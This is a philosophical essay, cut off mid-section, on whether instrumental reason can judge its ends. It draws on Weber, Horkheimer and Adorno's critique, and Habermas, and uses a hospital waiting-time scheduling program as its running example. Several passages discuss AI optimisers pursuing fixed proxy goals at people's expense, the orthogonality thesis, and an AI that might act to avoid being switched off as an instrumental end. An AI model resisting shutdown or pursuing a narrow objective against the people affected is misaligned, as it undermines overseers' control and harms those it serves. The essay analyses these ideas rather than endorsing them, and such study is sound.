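# Can a goal-directed system assess the ends it pursues?

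## What it means to assess an end

Instrumental reason is the use of reason to find effective means to ends that the reasoner takes as given. Few people doubt that it makes up a large part of thinking about what to do, but they disagree about whether it is the whole. Critical theorists, a group of mostly German philosophers and sociologists, argued in the twentieth century that reason reduced to this task cannot judge the ends it serves. Others have answered that people do judge their ends, through reflection or in argument with one another, and that they learn better ones from experience. Instrumentalists reply that nothing can count against an end except some other end. This old dispute now also matters to engineers, because people build capable machines by giving them something to pursue.

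Suppose a hospital's managers install a scheduling program and instruct it to cut waiting times. Using referral dates, surgeons' rotas and ten years of missed appointments, it finds that the Tuesday clinic runs half empty and that a reminder two days ahead works better than one the night before, and the queue shrinks. The program could show the managers how far off their end is, what achieving it would require, and which bottleneck matters most. But nothing in the program, as described, bears on whether shorter waits are worth what the hospital gives up for them.

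Parts of this case are real. England's standard is for 92% of patients to start hospital treatment within 18 weeks of referral. Infobae's *El Servicio de Salud británico utilizará una herramienta de triaje con IA* (2026) reports that the health service has not met that standard since 2016, recently reached an interim target of 65.3%, and is about to put an AI triage tool into its patient app, partly to reduce waits. BBC News' *Targets blamed for blindness* (2003) reported that Richard Harrad, clinical director of Bristol Eye Hospital, told a committee of MPs that the hospital had met its waiting-time targets for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. It also reported the claim that 25 people went blind or lost some of their sight as a result. HSSIB, the body that investigates patient safety in England's health service, found that hospitals under the 18-week standard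 also put newly referred patients ahead of follow-up patients, although in eye care, follow-up patients with glaucoma run the greatest risk of avoidable sight loss.

### Means and ends

A means is something an agent does to help bring about an end, and it need not be certain to work. Means usually cause the end, but *Instrumental Rationality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) also counts actions that are part of the end, meet a precondition for it or prevent something that would block it. If the end is to shrink the queue, opening a Saturday clinic is a cause of that end, and treating the patient at the head of the queue is part of it.

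A final end, or simply an end, is what an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental end is one the agent pursues only because it helps to reach something else. Shorter waits are surely an instrumental end for the managers, who want patients to get treatment before they get worse. The program has no further goal beyond lowering the number. The same target can therefore be instrumental for the people who set it and final for the system that pursues it.

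In *Instrumental Rationality*, the philosopher Jonathan Way gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for her to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to do nothing to achieve her end. But Way adds that people ought not to take wicked or crazy means to an end. So a person's actions can fit her ends and still not be what she ought to do.

### Weber's two types of rational action

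The sociologist Max Weber (1947) divided action into four types in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, an English translation of work he wrote before his death in 1920. He placed two of them, action from habit and action from emotion, at the edge of meaningful conduct, and classed the other two as rational.

Action is instrumentally rational (*zweckrational*) when the agent weighs the end, the means and the side effects. A manager acts in this way when she compares Saturday clinics with buying operations from a private hospital by what each would cost and how it would affect staff turnover. Action is value-rational (*wertrational*) when the agent acts from a conscious belief that some way of behaving has value for its own sake, whatever the prospects of success. Weber's examples are people who do what they believe duty, honour, a religious call or loyalty to a cause requires,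 regardless of the consequences for themselves. A booking clerk acts in this way when she refuses to falsify the waiting list, knowing that her refusal will change nothing and may lose her the job.

Under Weber's definitions, both instrumentally rational and value-rational agents can leave the worth of their ends unexamined. Instrumentally rational action covers more than the choice of means, since it includes weighing one end against another. The agent may use absolute values to decide between ends, in which case only her choice of means is instrumentally rational. Or she may treat her ends as "given subjective wants", rank them by urgency and satisfy them as far as possible in that order, without asking whether the wants are good ones. A value-rational agent may not have asked whether her end is good either. The clerk's action counts as value-rational because she is certain that honesty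 matters, and a fanatic's would count for the same reason.

Weber also held that absolute values are always irrational from the instrumental standpoint, because the more unconditionally someone serves a value, the less she attends to consequences. Talcott Parsons, who edited the translation, noted that Weber's usage shifts over the text until the instrumental type refers mainly to the choice of means. Max Horkheimer later used "instrumental reason" in a similar sense, contrasting it with "objective reason", his term for reason that can determine which ends are worth pursuing.

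### The standard formal picture

Expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, makes the role of the end exact. A utility function U gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A probability function P gives the chance of each outcome s if the agent performs act a. The agent should then choose the act with the highest expected utility:

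EU(a) = Σ P(s|a) · U(s)

In words: multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability given the act, and add up the results.

Suppose an eye clinic has one open appointment. The program can give it to a newly referred patient who is about to pass 18 weeks (act A) or to a glaucoma patient whose follow-up is overdue (act B). As illustrative figures, the glaucoma patient has a 10% chance of losing her sight under act A and a 2% chance under act B, and the new patient is certain to be late under act B. Two utility functions can score these outcomes. U₁ depends only on whether the new patient is on time, and awards one point if so. U₂ awards the same point but subtracts 100 if the glaucoma patient loses her sight.

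| Outcome | P given A | P given B | U₁ | U₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New patient on time, sight kept | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| New patient on time, sight lost | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | −99 |
| New patient late, sight kept | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| New patient late, sight lost | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | −100 |

Under U₁, act A scores 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 1 = 1 and act B scores 0, so the new patient gets the appointment. Under U₂, act A scores 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × (−99) = −9 and act B scores 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × (−100) = −2, so the glaucoma patient gets it.

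Both calculations use the same probabilities and arithmetic. Only U differs, and the formula has no step for examining it. Better knowledge would not add such a step. If the program learned that the glaucoma patient was certain to go blind without this appointment, act A would still score exactly 1 under U₁, because U₁ does not count her sight.

Anyone using the expected utility formula has to supply not only a ranking of the outcomes but also how much better one is than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the formula with a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain and must decide whether to carry an umbrella. If she rates being dry but encumbered at 5, wet at 0 and dry with free hands at 10, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 to 4. If she rates them at 4, 2 and 8 instead, the ranking is the same, but leaving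 the umbrella at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4.

Ends may still be open to judgement, because the formula does not specify where U comes from. Most decision theorists now treat U as a measure of the agent's preferences, but the philosopher John Broome treats it as a measure of what is objectively better, and the mathematics is compatible with both views. Someone who believes that reason can judge ends may hold that the judging happens before the calculation starts. The theory does require preferences to be consistent, so an agent who prefers x to y and y to z must prefer x to z. But a hospital could meet this requirement while preferring punctuality to eyesight.

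AI research adopted this picture along with the formula. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, describe what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the standard model, in which engineers build an optimising machine and give it an objective that stays fixed however good the machine becomes at reaching it. They call this ability instrumental intelligence and distinguish it from general intelligence, which they expect to include reflecting on goals and possibly revising them. They also cite the philosopher Olav Vassend's observation that nothing in the formal theory stops an agent from updating its utilities while holding its probabilities fixed, though theorists have rarely considered it. The lack of rules for revising U is therefore partly a habit of the field. Still, an agent can use evidence to update P, and it is much less clear what it would use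 to update U.

### Four senses of reflecting on an end

People who disagree about whether a machine could reflect on its ends often have different activities in mind. The least demanding is describing an end, or stating what it is. The scheduling program can do this if someone has enabled it to print its objective, which is to minimise the share of patients who wait more than 18 weeks between referral and treatment. It could describe a rival program's objectives equally well, since describing an objective doesn't commit the program to anything.

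Checking an end means asking whether it is clear, attainable, consistent with the agent's other ends and based on true beliefs. A capable program could do much of this. It could point out that "waiting times" is unclear because it leaves out most of the people Harrad was worried about. According to Visionary's *Hidden NHS eye care delays risk avoidable sight loss for patients*, more than 11.4 million people are waiting for follow-up care, and hospitals have no duty to record and publish how long they wait. In eye care, these patients face nine times the risk of avoidable sight loss that new patients do. To assess attainability, the program could report ten years of missed targets. It could also find that the ends conflict. The Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026) concludes that the government's competing demands on the health service make it unlikely to achieve any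 of its goals. Finally, the program could test the belief that prompt first appointments mean less harm from delay, which Bristol's experience contradicts. Such checks can save a hospital from serious mistakes, but a consistency check cannot show managers which of two conflicting ends should give way.

To judge an end is to ask whether it is worth pursuing, by a standard other than that end itself. Harrad's evidence showed that the waiting-time target was a bad one when judged by patients' sight. That was a fairly easy judgement, since the target had only ever been an instrumental end. It is harder to say whether preserving sight is worth pursuing, by what standard, and whether that standard is anything more than a further end. The *Instrumental Rationality* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the starker case of a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war,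 and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. If he intends to press the button, his attitudes are coherent. He ought to intend this on theories that derive reasons from desires, but presumably not on theories that derive them from what has value independently of anyone's desires.

Müller and Cannon apply the same distinction to an imagined Go program, vastly improved but with purely instrumental intelligence. Such a program could think that it cannot win if someone switches it off, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. They doubt that there is a principled reason why it could have the first thought but not the second.

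Revising an end means judging it and changing what one pursues as a result. If the managers replace U₁ with U₂, the program will behave better, but the managers will have done the revising. A software fault that scrambled U would change the program's end without anyone having revised it. A person can also judge an end to be bad and keep pursuing it. *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024) describes deliberation as practical partly because reflection about action directly moves people to act. Whether such reflection would move a machine is a separate question from whether the machine could reach the right verdict.

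Hardly anyone denies that a system built to find means could describe its end and check it. People disagree mainly about whether it could judge and revise that end.

### Two readings of indifference to values

In discussions of AI, "indifferent to values" can refer to two very different machines. One regards nothing as worth pursuing. In the formula, its U gives every outcome the same number, so every act has the same expected utility and the machine has no basis for preferring one to another. It might give the eye clinic's free appointment to anybody or to nobody. Müller and Cannon consider an AI that lacks motivation altogether and ask whether it would be a danger to humanity at all.

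The other machine cares only about its given end. The scheduling program running on U₁ is an example. It will work through every rota in the building to get one more patient in under 18 weeks. It is indifferent only to what U₁ leaves out, so "on time, sight kept" and "on time, sight lost" both score 1. Another example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's machine that exists to maximise the number of paperclips. People who worry about an indifferent AI nearly always mean this kind, and calling it indifferent can hide how strongly it prefers some outcomes to others.

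If judging ends belongs to the same ability as finding means, a system that became much better at planning should also become a better judge of what it plans for. If those judgements also changed what it pursued, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final end, would be mostly false. A program could plan better than every hospital manager in England and still pursue the 18-week figure if the two abilities are separate, and choosing a good end would then be left entirely to the people who set it.

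## Critical theory's claim that instrumental reason cannot judge its ends

Max Horkheimer, who led the German thinkers known as the Frankfurt School, believed that modern people were losing the ability to choose good ends by reasoning. He was running the Institute of Social Research in Frankfurt when Hitler became Chancellor in 1933. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Horkheimer*, the Gestapo seized the Institute's building, Horkheimer lost his professorship, and he later moved to the United States, where he spent the war. He wanted to know what someone who thinks reasoning is the skill of finding means could say to people who would gain from a dictatorship.

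Horkheimer gives his plainest answer in *Eclipse of Reason* (1947), which he expanded from lectures at Columbia University in 1944. He argues that reason, as modern people understand it, cannot determine which ends are worth pursuing. He and the philosopher Theodor Adorno further argue in *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947), which they had circulated as a typescript in 1944, that reason without ends of its own still serves survival and power, so it only looks neutral.

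### Subjective and objective reason

Horkheimer begins with an ordinary man who is asked what reason is. The man hesitates because he can't see what there is to ask. When pressed, he replies that reasonable things are useful, and that a reasonable person can decide what is useful to him. Horkheimer calls reason in this sense subjective reason, which is another name for instrumental reason. It is the ability to classify, infer and deduce, whatever the subject matter, and to fit means to purposes that the reasoner more or less takes for granted. In the end, he writes, it comes down to calculating probabilities and so matching the right means to a given end. This is very nearly the expected utility formula in words, with the utility function U supplied from outside.

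People who reason in this way can still think about their ends, but they ask only whether an aim serves somebody's interests, above all the survival of a person or a community. A minister who reflects on the whole social order is still using subjective reason if she asks only that question. She does not consider that an aim could be reasonable for its own sake, because of qualities that insight finds in it, even if nobody gains from it.

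Objective reason is reason that can make that kind of judgement. Horkheimer finds it in Plato, Aristotle, the medieval scholastics and the German idealists. They thought reason existed in nature, in institutions and in the relations between classes, as well as in people's minds. They tried to describe a comprehensive order of all beings, including human beings and their aims, and they considered a person's life reasonable to the degree that it fitted this order. Calculation had a subordinate place in this scheme. A follower of Aristotle who had to choose between punctual appointments and patients' eyesight would ask what medicine is for and what place sight has in a good human life.

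Horkheimer traces how the subjective idea of reason displaced the objective one. He holds that both ideas were present from the start, and he concedes that reason never really directed social reality. Individual thinkers used their own judgement to dissolve superstition, but to call a myth false they had to rely on concepts that they took to be true. The Pythagoreans' theory of numbers, for example, grew out of myths about the stars, and Platonists turned it into a theory of ideas that exist beyond anyone's thinking. Each round of criticism therefore left some concepts accepted as objectively true, until thinkers criticized the notion of objective truth itself. Horkheimer argues that the basic concepts were then only "formal shells", and he calls this the formalization of reason.

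Horkheimer's example is Bertrand Russell. Russell held that a factual judgement can be true whatever anyone thinks of it, and that ethical judgements have no comparable property. Yet he also wrote that he would see what is horrible as horrible. Horkheimer admires the inconsistency, but claims that a consistent Russell would have to admit that no actions are horrible and that the evil he sees is an illusion. That claim is too strong, because someone who thinks that horror depends on human responses can still say that torture is horrible and act to stop it. But he can't show a person who feels no horror that she is mistaken, and this weaker point is enough for Horkheimer's argument.

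### The argument in steps

Horkheimer's main examples are justice, equality, happiness and tolerance. People still pursue them, and some countries have written them into their highest laws. But on the subjective view, nobody can use reason to show that any of these ideals is closer to the truth than its opposite. Saying that justice is better in itself than injustice then sounds as empty as saying that red is more beautiful than blue.

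1. Subjective reason assesses a thing by how well it serves some purpose.
2. To assess a thing in this way is to treat it as a means to that purpose.
3. A final end, considered as final, is not a means to anything.
4. So subjective reason cannot assess a final end, or rank one final end above another.
5. Modern societies recognise no reason except subjective reason.
6. So nothing that modern societies recognise as reason can count for or against a final end, such as justice pursued for its own sake.

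Horkheimer states the second and third steps almost in passing, when he remarks that people can use subjective reason to compare two aims only if both serve a third. Hospital managers can compare prompt first appointments with timely follow-ups by asking which saves more patients' sight. But if they ask whether sight matters more in itself than punctuality, they have no third aim to use.

The argument is partly conceptual and partly historical. Steps 1 to 4 are the conceptual part, and they follow almost directly from the definition of subjective reason, so they prove less than Horkheimer wants. An instrumentalist can accept all four and still deny that anything has been lost, because she thinks people never had any other kind of reason. To claim that reason has been eclipsed, Horkheimer needs the further premise that reason can be more than subjective, and the six steps don't supply it.

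Step 4 also leaves room for a good deal of criticism, because subjective reason can still check the beliefs behind an end, and some terrible ends rest on false ones. A slaveholder who wants to keep an inferior people in its place, for example, falsely believes that the people he enslaves are inferior. He can lose that end by learning the facts, without anyone having to rank it against another. Horkheimer says little about such cases, though they probably cover much of what people hope for when they appeal to reason against injustice.

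Horkheimer gives little evidence for step 5, the historical claim. He cites an imagined ordinary man, English philosophy since Locke, Russell, the positivists and pragmatists of his day, and Weber, whom he criticizes in a note for conceiving of no rationality that could distinguish one end from another. This may fairly describe some intellectuals in the 1940s, but it doesn't show that judges, priests or parents had stopped arguing about justice as though reasons mattered. Horkheimer would reply that old ideals can keep their prestige for a while after losing their rational basis, and that the loss becomes apparent when interests change.

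Horkheimer's dictatorship example is meant to show which objections people could not make if they held the subjective view of reason. In the age of free markets, he writes, many people accepted institutions based on human rights because these were a good instrument for controlling governments and keeping the peace. Suppose that powerful economic groups now find it more useful to abolish majority rule. On the subjective view, others can warn them that the plan might backfire, but can raise no further objection founded on reason. The example doesn't show that a better-founded belief in human rights would have stopped anyone. Horkheimer and Adorno themselves describe the atrocities of the Reformation and Counter-Reformation as carrying out the principle of faith, and the perpetrators had objective ends.

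Horkheimer adds that if these groups had a real chance of success, they would "simply be foolish not to take it". But according to step 4, nobody is foolish for not wanting power. The remark makes sense only if the groups already want to secure and enlarge their position, and Horkheimer treats this desire as though it were part of subjective reason.

### Self-preservation and domination

Horkheimer and Adorno give the explanation in "The Concept of Enlightenment", the opening chapter of *Dialectic of Enlightenment*. They use "enlightenment" very broadly, to mean the advance of thought since the earliest myths. Its aim was always to free people from fear and make them masters. People who lived at the mercy of storms and animals learned to name things, then to classify them, and then to predict and use them. A concept works like a hand tool, because it stays the same in different situations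 and fits things where someone can take hold of them. By the time of Francis Bacon, the English philosopher who promoted experimental science around 1600, knowledge and power had become the same thing. The enlightened thinker knows things as a dictator knows people, to the extent that he can manipulate them.

On this account, survival set the standards of good reasoning, and sudden death is the surest sign that someone has reasoned badly. Horkheimer and Adorno write that when a system of beliefs doesn't match the facts, the bridge collapses, the crop fails or the medicine makes the patient ill.

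If reason can't rank one desire above another, something else has to settle what people do. Self-preservation looks like the most plausible guide, because in a market economy each person must fend for himself. Horkheimer and Adorno quote Spinoza's statement that the effort to preserve oneself is the first and only basis of virtue, and call it the true maxim of Western civilisation.

Horkheimer and Adorno argue that survival requires domination. They read Odysseus's encounter with the Sirens, whose song lures everyone who hears it to destruction, as an allegory in which people master nature only by mastering other people and themselves. To get past the Sirens, Odysseus plugs his rowers' ears with wax, orders them to row with all their strength, and has himself tied to the mast. Everyone survives, but the rowers never hear the song, and Odysseus, who hears it, can only struggle against his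 ropes.

They therefore regard the neutrality of reason as only apparent. Reason has no greater affinity with violence than with mediation, they write, "as long as one does not ask who is applying it". A method that serves every end equally well will in practice serve the ends of whoever can use it. The scheduling program could be used just as well to protect glaucoma patients as to meet the 18-week target. It is used to meet the target because managers and ministers, not patients, choose its objective.

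Herbert Marcuse, another member of the Institute, extended this point to the design of machines. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) he argued that the purposes of those in control shape what engineers build, so technology is not neutral even before anyone uses it. For example, booking software that has a field for the referral date but none for an overdue follow-up is built in a way that favours new patients.

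Horkheimer and Adorno conflate several claims. Thinking may well have developed because it helped people survive, and powerful people may well gain most from it now. Even if both claims are true, it does not follow that someone who reasons only about means must put survival first. Weber's value-rational agents, for example, may plan carefully and die for a cause. The claim about self-preservation is more convincing as an account of what happens to people in societies where everyone has to compete for a living.

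Critical theory's claim that instrumental reason cannot judge its ends includes an argument that self-preservation defeats itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the more completely people devote themselves to self-preservation, the less they understand why what they are preserving matters. Horkheimer observes that people come to value even health and happiness for what these enable them to do. Someone who sleeps well in order to work well, and works in order to stay employed, may be unable to say what the job is for.

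### Juliette and the arguments against cruelty

The second excursus of *Dialectic of Enlightenment* tests calculating reason on an extreme case, Juliette, the heroine of a late eighteenth-century novel by the Marquis de Sade. She prospers through theft, torture and murder, while her sister Justine suffers for her goodness. Horkheimer and Adorno read Juliette alongside Immanuel Kant, who defined enlightenment as the ability to use one's own understanding without direction from another. Juliette has that ability, and she loves systems and logic and takes science as her creed.

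Juliette is also very self-controlled. She advises a criminal to think the plan over for several days, consider every consequence, and ask what might help and what might give the criminal away. The murderer should practise looking calm and get rid of pangs of conscience by making crime a habit. Horkheimer and Adorno set this beside Kant's teaching that virtue requires people to control their feelings by reason and presupposes a kind of apathy. Kant and Juliette recommend much the same self-command, which does not determine whether a person will use it to keep promises or to kill. Horkheimer and Adorno conclude that reason, as the organ of planning, is "neutral with regard to ends".

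In the chapter, Sade's characters and the philosophers quoted beside them reject the usual arguments against cruelty. Juliette dismisses God's commands because nobody has proved that God exists, and she finds the idea of a dead God self-contradictory. Remorse cannot change the past, and Spinoza had already taught that whoever repents is twice as unhappy. Juliette's friend Clairwil calls pity a weakness born of fear and misfortune, and Kant thought it soft-hearted and lacking the dignity of virtue. Kant wanted to replace it with a general benevolence towards humanity, but Horkheimer and Adorno answer that purely calculating reason justifies love for everyone no better than love for one person.

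That leaves Kant's principle of mutual respect, which he called a fact of reason. Horkheimer and Adorno reply that facts count for nothing where they do not exist, and that Juliette feels no such respect. They add that, by strictly enlightened standards, a citizen who gave up a profit purely out of respect for the moral law would be a superstitious fool. But Kant presented the moral law as binding on people whatever they feel, so Juliette's lack of feeling doesn't refute him. They also claim that his theory of knowledge gives the principle no support, but they do little to show it.

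The arguments that Sade's villains give for cruelty are no better. The gang leader Dorval claims that the strong obey nature when they rob the weak, since they only use the gifts that nature gave them. He treats a fact about strength as permission. Horkheimer and Adorno say that Juliette merely replaces one unfounded value judgement with its opposite. Calculation therefore gives her no reason for or against cruelty.

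A novel can't prove that real people reason like this, and Sade arranged for Juliette to get away with her crimes. An instrumentalist could reply that most murderers end up worse off for it. But this reply makes the case against cruelty depend on the chances of getting caught, which is what Horkheimer objected to.

Horkheimer and Adorno do not defend pity, because they think it conflicts with justice. Someone who helps one beggar out of kindness leaves in place the arrangement that produces beggars, so pity is, in their phrase, "always too little". They want to criticize the whole arrangement, and they have to say what kind of reasoning could supply that criticism.

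### Whether reason can criticise itself

Horkheimer cannot simply ask people to return to objective reason, because he had already argued that nobody can know the order it describes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasoned in a 1933 essay that knowledge of the infinite would have to be infinite, while humans have only finite knowledge of changing historical conditions. In *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, he and Adorno also hold that the medieval hierarchy of nature reflected medieval society, and that later attempts to demonstrate a new order of values are dishonest. They write in *The Concept of Enlightenment* that the concepts of Plato and Aristotle gave the status of true reality to the conditions of their day, including the inferior position of women, children and slaves.

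This is a problem for Horkheimer on his own terms. If nobody can know an objective order of ends, subjective reason may be the only kind of reason, in which case he has no standard for judging its dominance to be a loss.

His solution is immanent critique, which judges a practice by standards its participants already accept. The critic compares what the practice promises with what it actually does. Enlightened thinkers promised people freedom from fear and control over their lives. Horkheimer and Adorno, writing during the Second World War, describe people who live in fear of losing their place in an economy that nobody seems to control. They could call this a failure by the Enlightenment's own standards, without appealing to a Platonic order. In their preface, they admit to begging a question by assuming that freedom in society is inseparable from enlightened thinking.

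They also argue that "reason" has two meanings in Kant's writings. It is a calculating agency that arranges the world for self-preservation, and it is also the idea of people living together freely and settling their conflicts in conscious solidarity. A critic can use the second meaning as a standard for judging what calculation has done.

Horkheimer and Adorno take from Hegel the notion of determinate negation, which means rejecting something in a way that brings out what would be better. Someone who sees that a life of pure self-preservation leaves little worth preserving has learned something about what a good life would need, whereas a sceptic who calls every end groundless learns nothing from rejecting any particular one.

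The method succeeds only in part when applied to Juliette. Horkheimer and Adorno notice that she enjoys sacrilege although she thinks nothing is sacred, so her pleasure depends on a belief she claims to have given up. They can also criticise her associate Sbrigani, who turns a means into an end by insisting on getting rich before he allows himself any pleasure. But if Juliette gave up sacrilege and remained cruel, she would accept no standard that her cruelty violates, and a critic working only from her own standards would have no basis for criticising her.

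Recent scholars find more in the book than a contest between standards. Fabian Freyenhagen, who edited the Berlin Journal of Critical Theory's anniversary issue *Dialectic of Enlightenment at 80* (2025), sees in its papers a shared view that readers should not separate the book's argument from how it is written. Plamen Andreev, for instance, treats the book's wild overstatements as a method for making readers experience society as a whole. Several contributors respond to Jürgen Habermas's charge that Horkheimer and Adorno use the very reason they condemn.

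Henry Pickford's paper in the same issue, on reason and self-reflection, starts from the philosopher Axel Honneth's reading of the book. On this reading, the book works by disclosure, which means that Horkheimer and Adorno describe familiar things so strangely that readers come to see their society as sick, and they don't rely on an argument from premises to convince them. Honneth accepts that this leaves open whether the descriptions are true. He thinks their truth depends on whether people later come to accept them and change how they live. That can't be a sufficient test, because fascist movements also gave people a new way of seeing their society, and many accepted it and changed how they lived.

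Pickford sees a further problem. The authors repeatedly call for reason to reflect on itself, but a reader who has only been shocked has not reflected much. His solution draws on Aristotle's distinction between two ways of exercising an ability. A process, such as losing weight, aims at a result and stops once it is reached, while an activity, such as seeing or living well, is complete at every moment and has no finishing point. Someone may lift weights to improve her health, but she isn't healthy in order to reach some later state, and her exercise and diet are part of being healthy. Pickford suggests that instrumental reasoning handles the aims of processes, and that many final ends are activities. Self-reflection would then be a lasting change in how a person thinks, not just a new belief about the dangers of calculation.

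Pickford offers this as a sketch. It improves on the view that reason only works out how to reach set targets, since it explains why someone might sensibly refuse to say what her health is for. But it gives little help in telling good ends from bad ones, because Juliette's devotion to crime and the scheduling program's task of minimizing late patients also have no finishing point.

The critique therefore needs a standard for what counts as damage, and for Horkheimer that was suffering. In the 1933 essay he called the human striving for happiness a natural fact that requires no justification. He meant this negatively, as a wish to be free of pain, and in his late notes he still held that critical theory could define the good only as the attempt to abolish evil. Adorno argued similarly in a conversation with the sociologist Arnold Gehlen, which Pickford quotes. When Gehlen asked how he knew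 what potential people had, Adorno replied that he didn't know it positively, but could tell from many things, including scientific findings, that the pressure to adapt was crippling people.

This is a reasonable position, since a doctor can recognise an injury without a theory of the perfect body. It also gives immanent critique more force than a consistency check, because an end that conflicts with the relief of suffering has to give way. But the premise that suffering matters does not come from immanent critique. An instrumentalist will count the relief of suffering as one more end, though one that almost everybody shares. Horkheimer would answer that demanding proof that suffering matters is a symptom of what has gone wrong with reason.

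### From societies to a single machine

Horkheimer and Adorno wrote about societies and people. In a 1966 preface, they said the book was based on social phenomena in America in the 1930s and 1940s. Machines appear in it as industrial equipment and as an image of what human thinking has become. In *The Concept of Enlightenment*, they write that thought now imitates the machine it has produced, so that the machine can finally replace it. They did not consider whether a machine might have ends of its own, although a 2018 paper applies their work to superintelligence.

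Steps 1 to 4 of the argument don't mention people, so they hold for anything whose reasoning consists entirely of finding means. The scheduling program is designed to reason this way. To apply the steps to a system that learned from human writing, which is full of arguments about justice and cruelty, someone would have to show that the system uses such arguments only as means to some other end.

The historical part of Horkheimer's argument does not apply to the scheduling program. He describes people who once had grounds for their ideals and lost them, but who still have the books and institutions in which those grounds survive. Nobody built the program to judge ends, so it had no such grounds to lose.

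The claim about self-preservation also can't simply be carried over to machines. Horkheimer and Adorno trace self-preservation to fear, bodily danger and an economy in which people must fend for themselves. A program running on U₁ has no such history. It might still act to stay switched on, for the same reason as Müller and Cannon's Go program, but staying on would then be an instrumental end, and the program would let itself be shut down whenever that served U₁ better. The prediction that machines will protect themselves has to rest on that kind of reasoning, and *Dialectic of Enlightenment* provides no evidence for the prediction.

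Immanent critique could work on a machine only if the machine had a standard richer than the end being criticised, and if recognising a failure to meet that standard changed what the machine did. The program that pursues U₁ meets neither condition, because its only standard is U₁ itself.

The critique applies much better to the institution around the program than to the program itself. A health service sets waiting-time targets in the name of patients' welfare, and a critic can use Harrad's evidence from Bristol to condemn the targets by that standard. The critic can also ask who chose the objective and whose waiting goes unrecorded. Neither step requires assuming anything about what the program can judge.

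## Habermas's reply that ends can be judged in open argument

Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), a German philosopher who had been Adorno's assistant in Frankfurt, agreed with Adorno and Horkheimer that skill in finding means cannot show which ends are good. But he thought they had overlooked what he called communicative reason, which people use every day when they seek agreement by giving each other reasons, testing them, and changing their minds in response. If he is right, people can judge an end without knowing any objective order of nature, by asking whether everyone it affects could accept it.

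### Why Horkheimer and Adorno found only control

Habermas blames the omission on what he calls the philosophy of the subject, which pictures a single mind facing a world of objects that it can know and alter. In Horkheimer and Adorno's history of reason, even other people appear mainly as things to control, as the rowers do to Odysseus. Anyone who looks for reason only in how a mind relates to objects will find only prediction and control, because objects cannot give reasons. Two people arguing about whether a plan is fair relate differently, since each addresses the other as someone who might be right.

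According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, Habermas thought that enlightened reason seems inseparable from domination only if one mistakes instrumental reason for all of reason. He had made a similar point against Marcuse in the 1960s, arguing that labour, which aims at technical control, and interaction, which aims at mutual understanding, cannot replace each other. So even if engineers build the purposes of those in control into their machines, citizens can still argue about what the machines are for.

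In *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity*, Habermas (1987) also disputes Horkheimer's claim that modern societies recognise only subjective reason. He argues that as religious world views lost their hold, science, morality and art separated, and each developed its own standards of argument. People could then treat the justice of a law as a separate question. He finds ideas of universal rights, however distorted, in constitutional government and democratic procedures, though he accepts that markets and states work against these ideas. The existence of courts and parliaments doesn't prove that reasons persuade anyone in them, but it means Horkheimer has to show that they don't.

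### The charge of performative contradiction

A speaker commits a performative contradiction when what she says conflicts with what she has to assume in order to say it. Someone who announces aloud that she is mute does this, and so does someone who asserts that it is raining but that she doesn't believe it. Habermas brings the charge against *Dialectic of Enlightenment*. Pickford's paper in the Berlin Journal of Critical Theory reconstructs it roughly as follows:

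1. When Horkheimer and Adorno assert something, they are using reason to aim at truth.
2. They assert that every use of reason aims at power and not at truth.
3. So their act of asserting this contradicts what they assert.

Habermas concludes that Horkheimer and Adorno must "leave at least one rational criterion intact" if they want to explain how all the others became corrupt. He compares them with Nietzsche, who gave up the claim to truth and treated value judgements as expressions of power. Nietzsche is more consistent, but he still wants to say that some kinds of power deserve esteem and others don't, and he has no standard left for judging which do.

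Horkheimer and Adorno knew about the paradox. In a short dialogue in their book, one speaker accuses a second of contradicting himself, and the second answers that the contradiction is a necessary response to a contradictory society. Habermas replies that nobody should remain in a paradox without making it plausible that there is no way out. Saying that they are only telling a history would not help them either. Pickford imagines a liar explaining how he came to lie, but the explanation is as doubtful as anything else he says.

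Horkheimer and Adorno do better to deny the second step. On Pickford's reading, they always treat reason as embodied in the institutions of a particular society. They can then claim that reason has taken a corrupt form in modern societies without denying that people can still use it to find things out. This removes the contradiction, but they then have to explain how uncorrupted reasoning works and where people can still find it, which Habermas thought they had failed to do.

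Pickford also objects that Habermas pictures reason as a logical calculator that accepts or rejects one proposition at a time. That may be fair, but a reader who has learned from the book to see her society differently will still have to state what she has learned as claims that others can accept or reject.

### Speaking to succeed and speaking to agree

Habermas set out his alternative in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes in detail. His central distinction is between strategic action, in which people influence others to achieve their own ends, and communicative action, in which they coordinate their actions by reaching an agreement based on reasons.

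Suppose a hospital manager wants the surgeons to accept Saturday clinics. She acts strategically if she tries to produce their consent by whatever means work. She might hint that the department's budget depends on it, or quote figures she knows are out of date. Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024), in *Talking existential risk into being*, give bargaining, hidden agendas and the use of authority as examples of strategic moves. The manager acts communicatively if she gives the surgeons reasons she thinks are good, and lets the plan depend on whether those reasons survive their objections. She has a goal in both cases, but in the second she pursues it only through an agreement the surgeons are free to refuse.

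Critics have rightly objected to Habermas's tendency to describe strategic action as selfish. For example, a charity worker who exaggerates a famine to raise donations acts strategically for other people's benefit.

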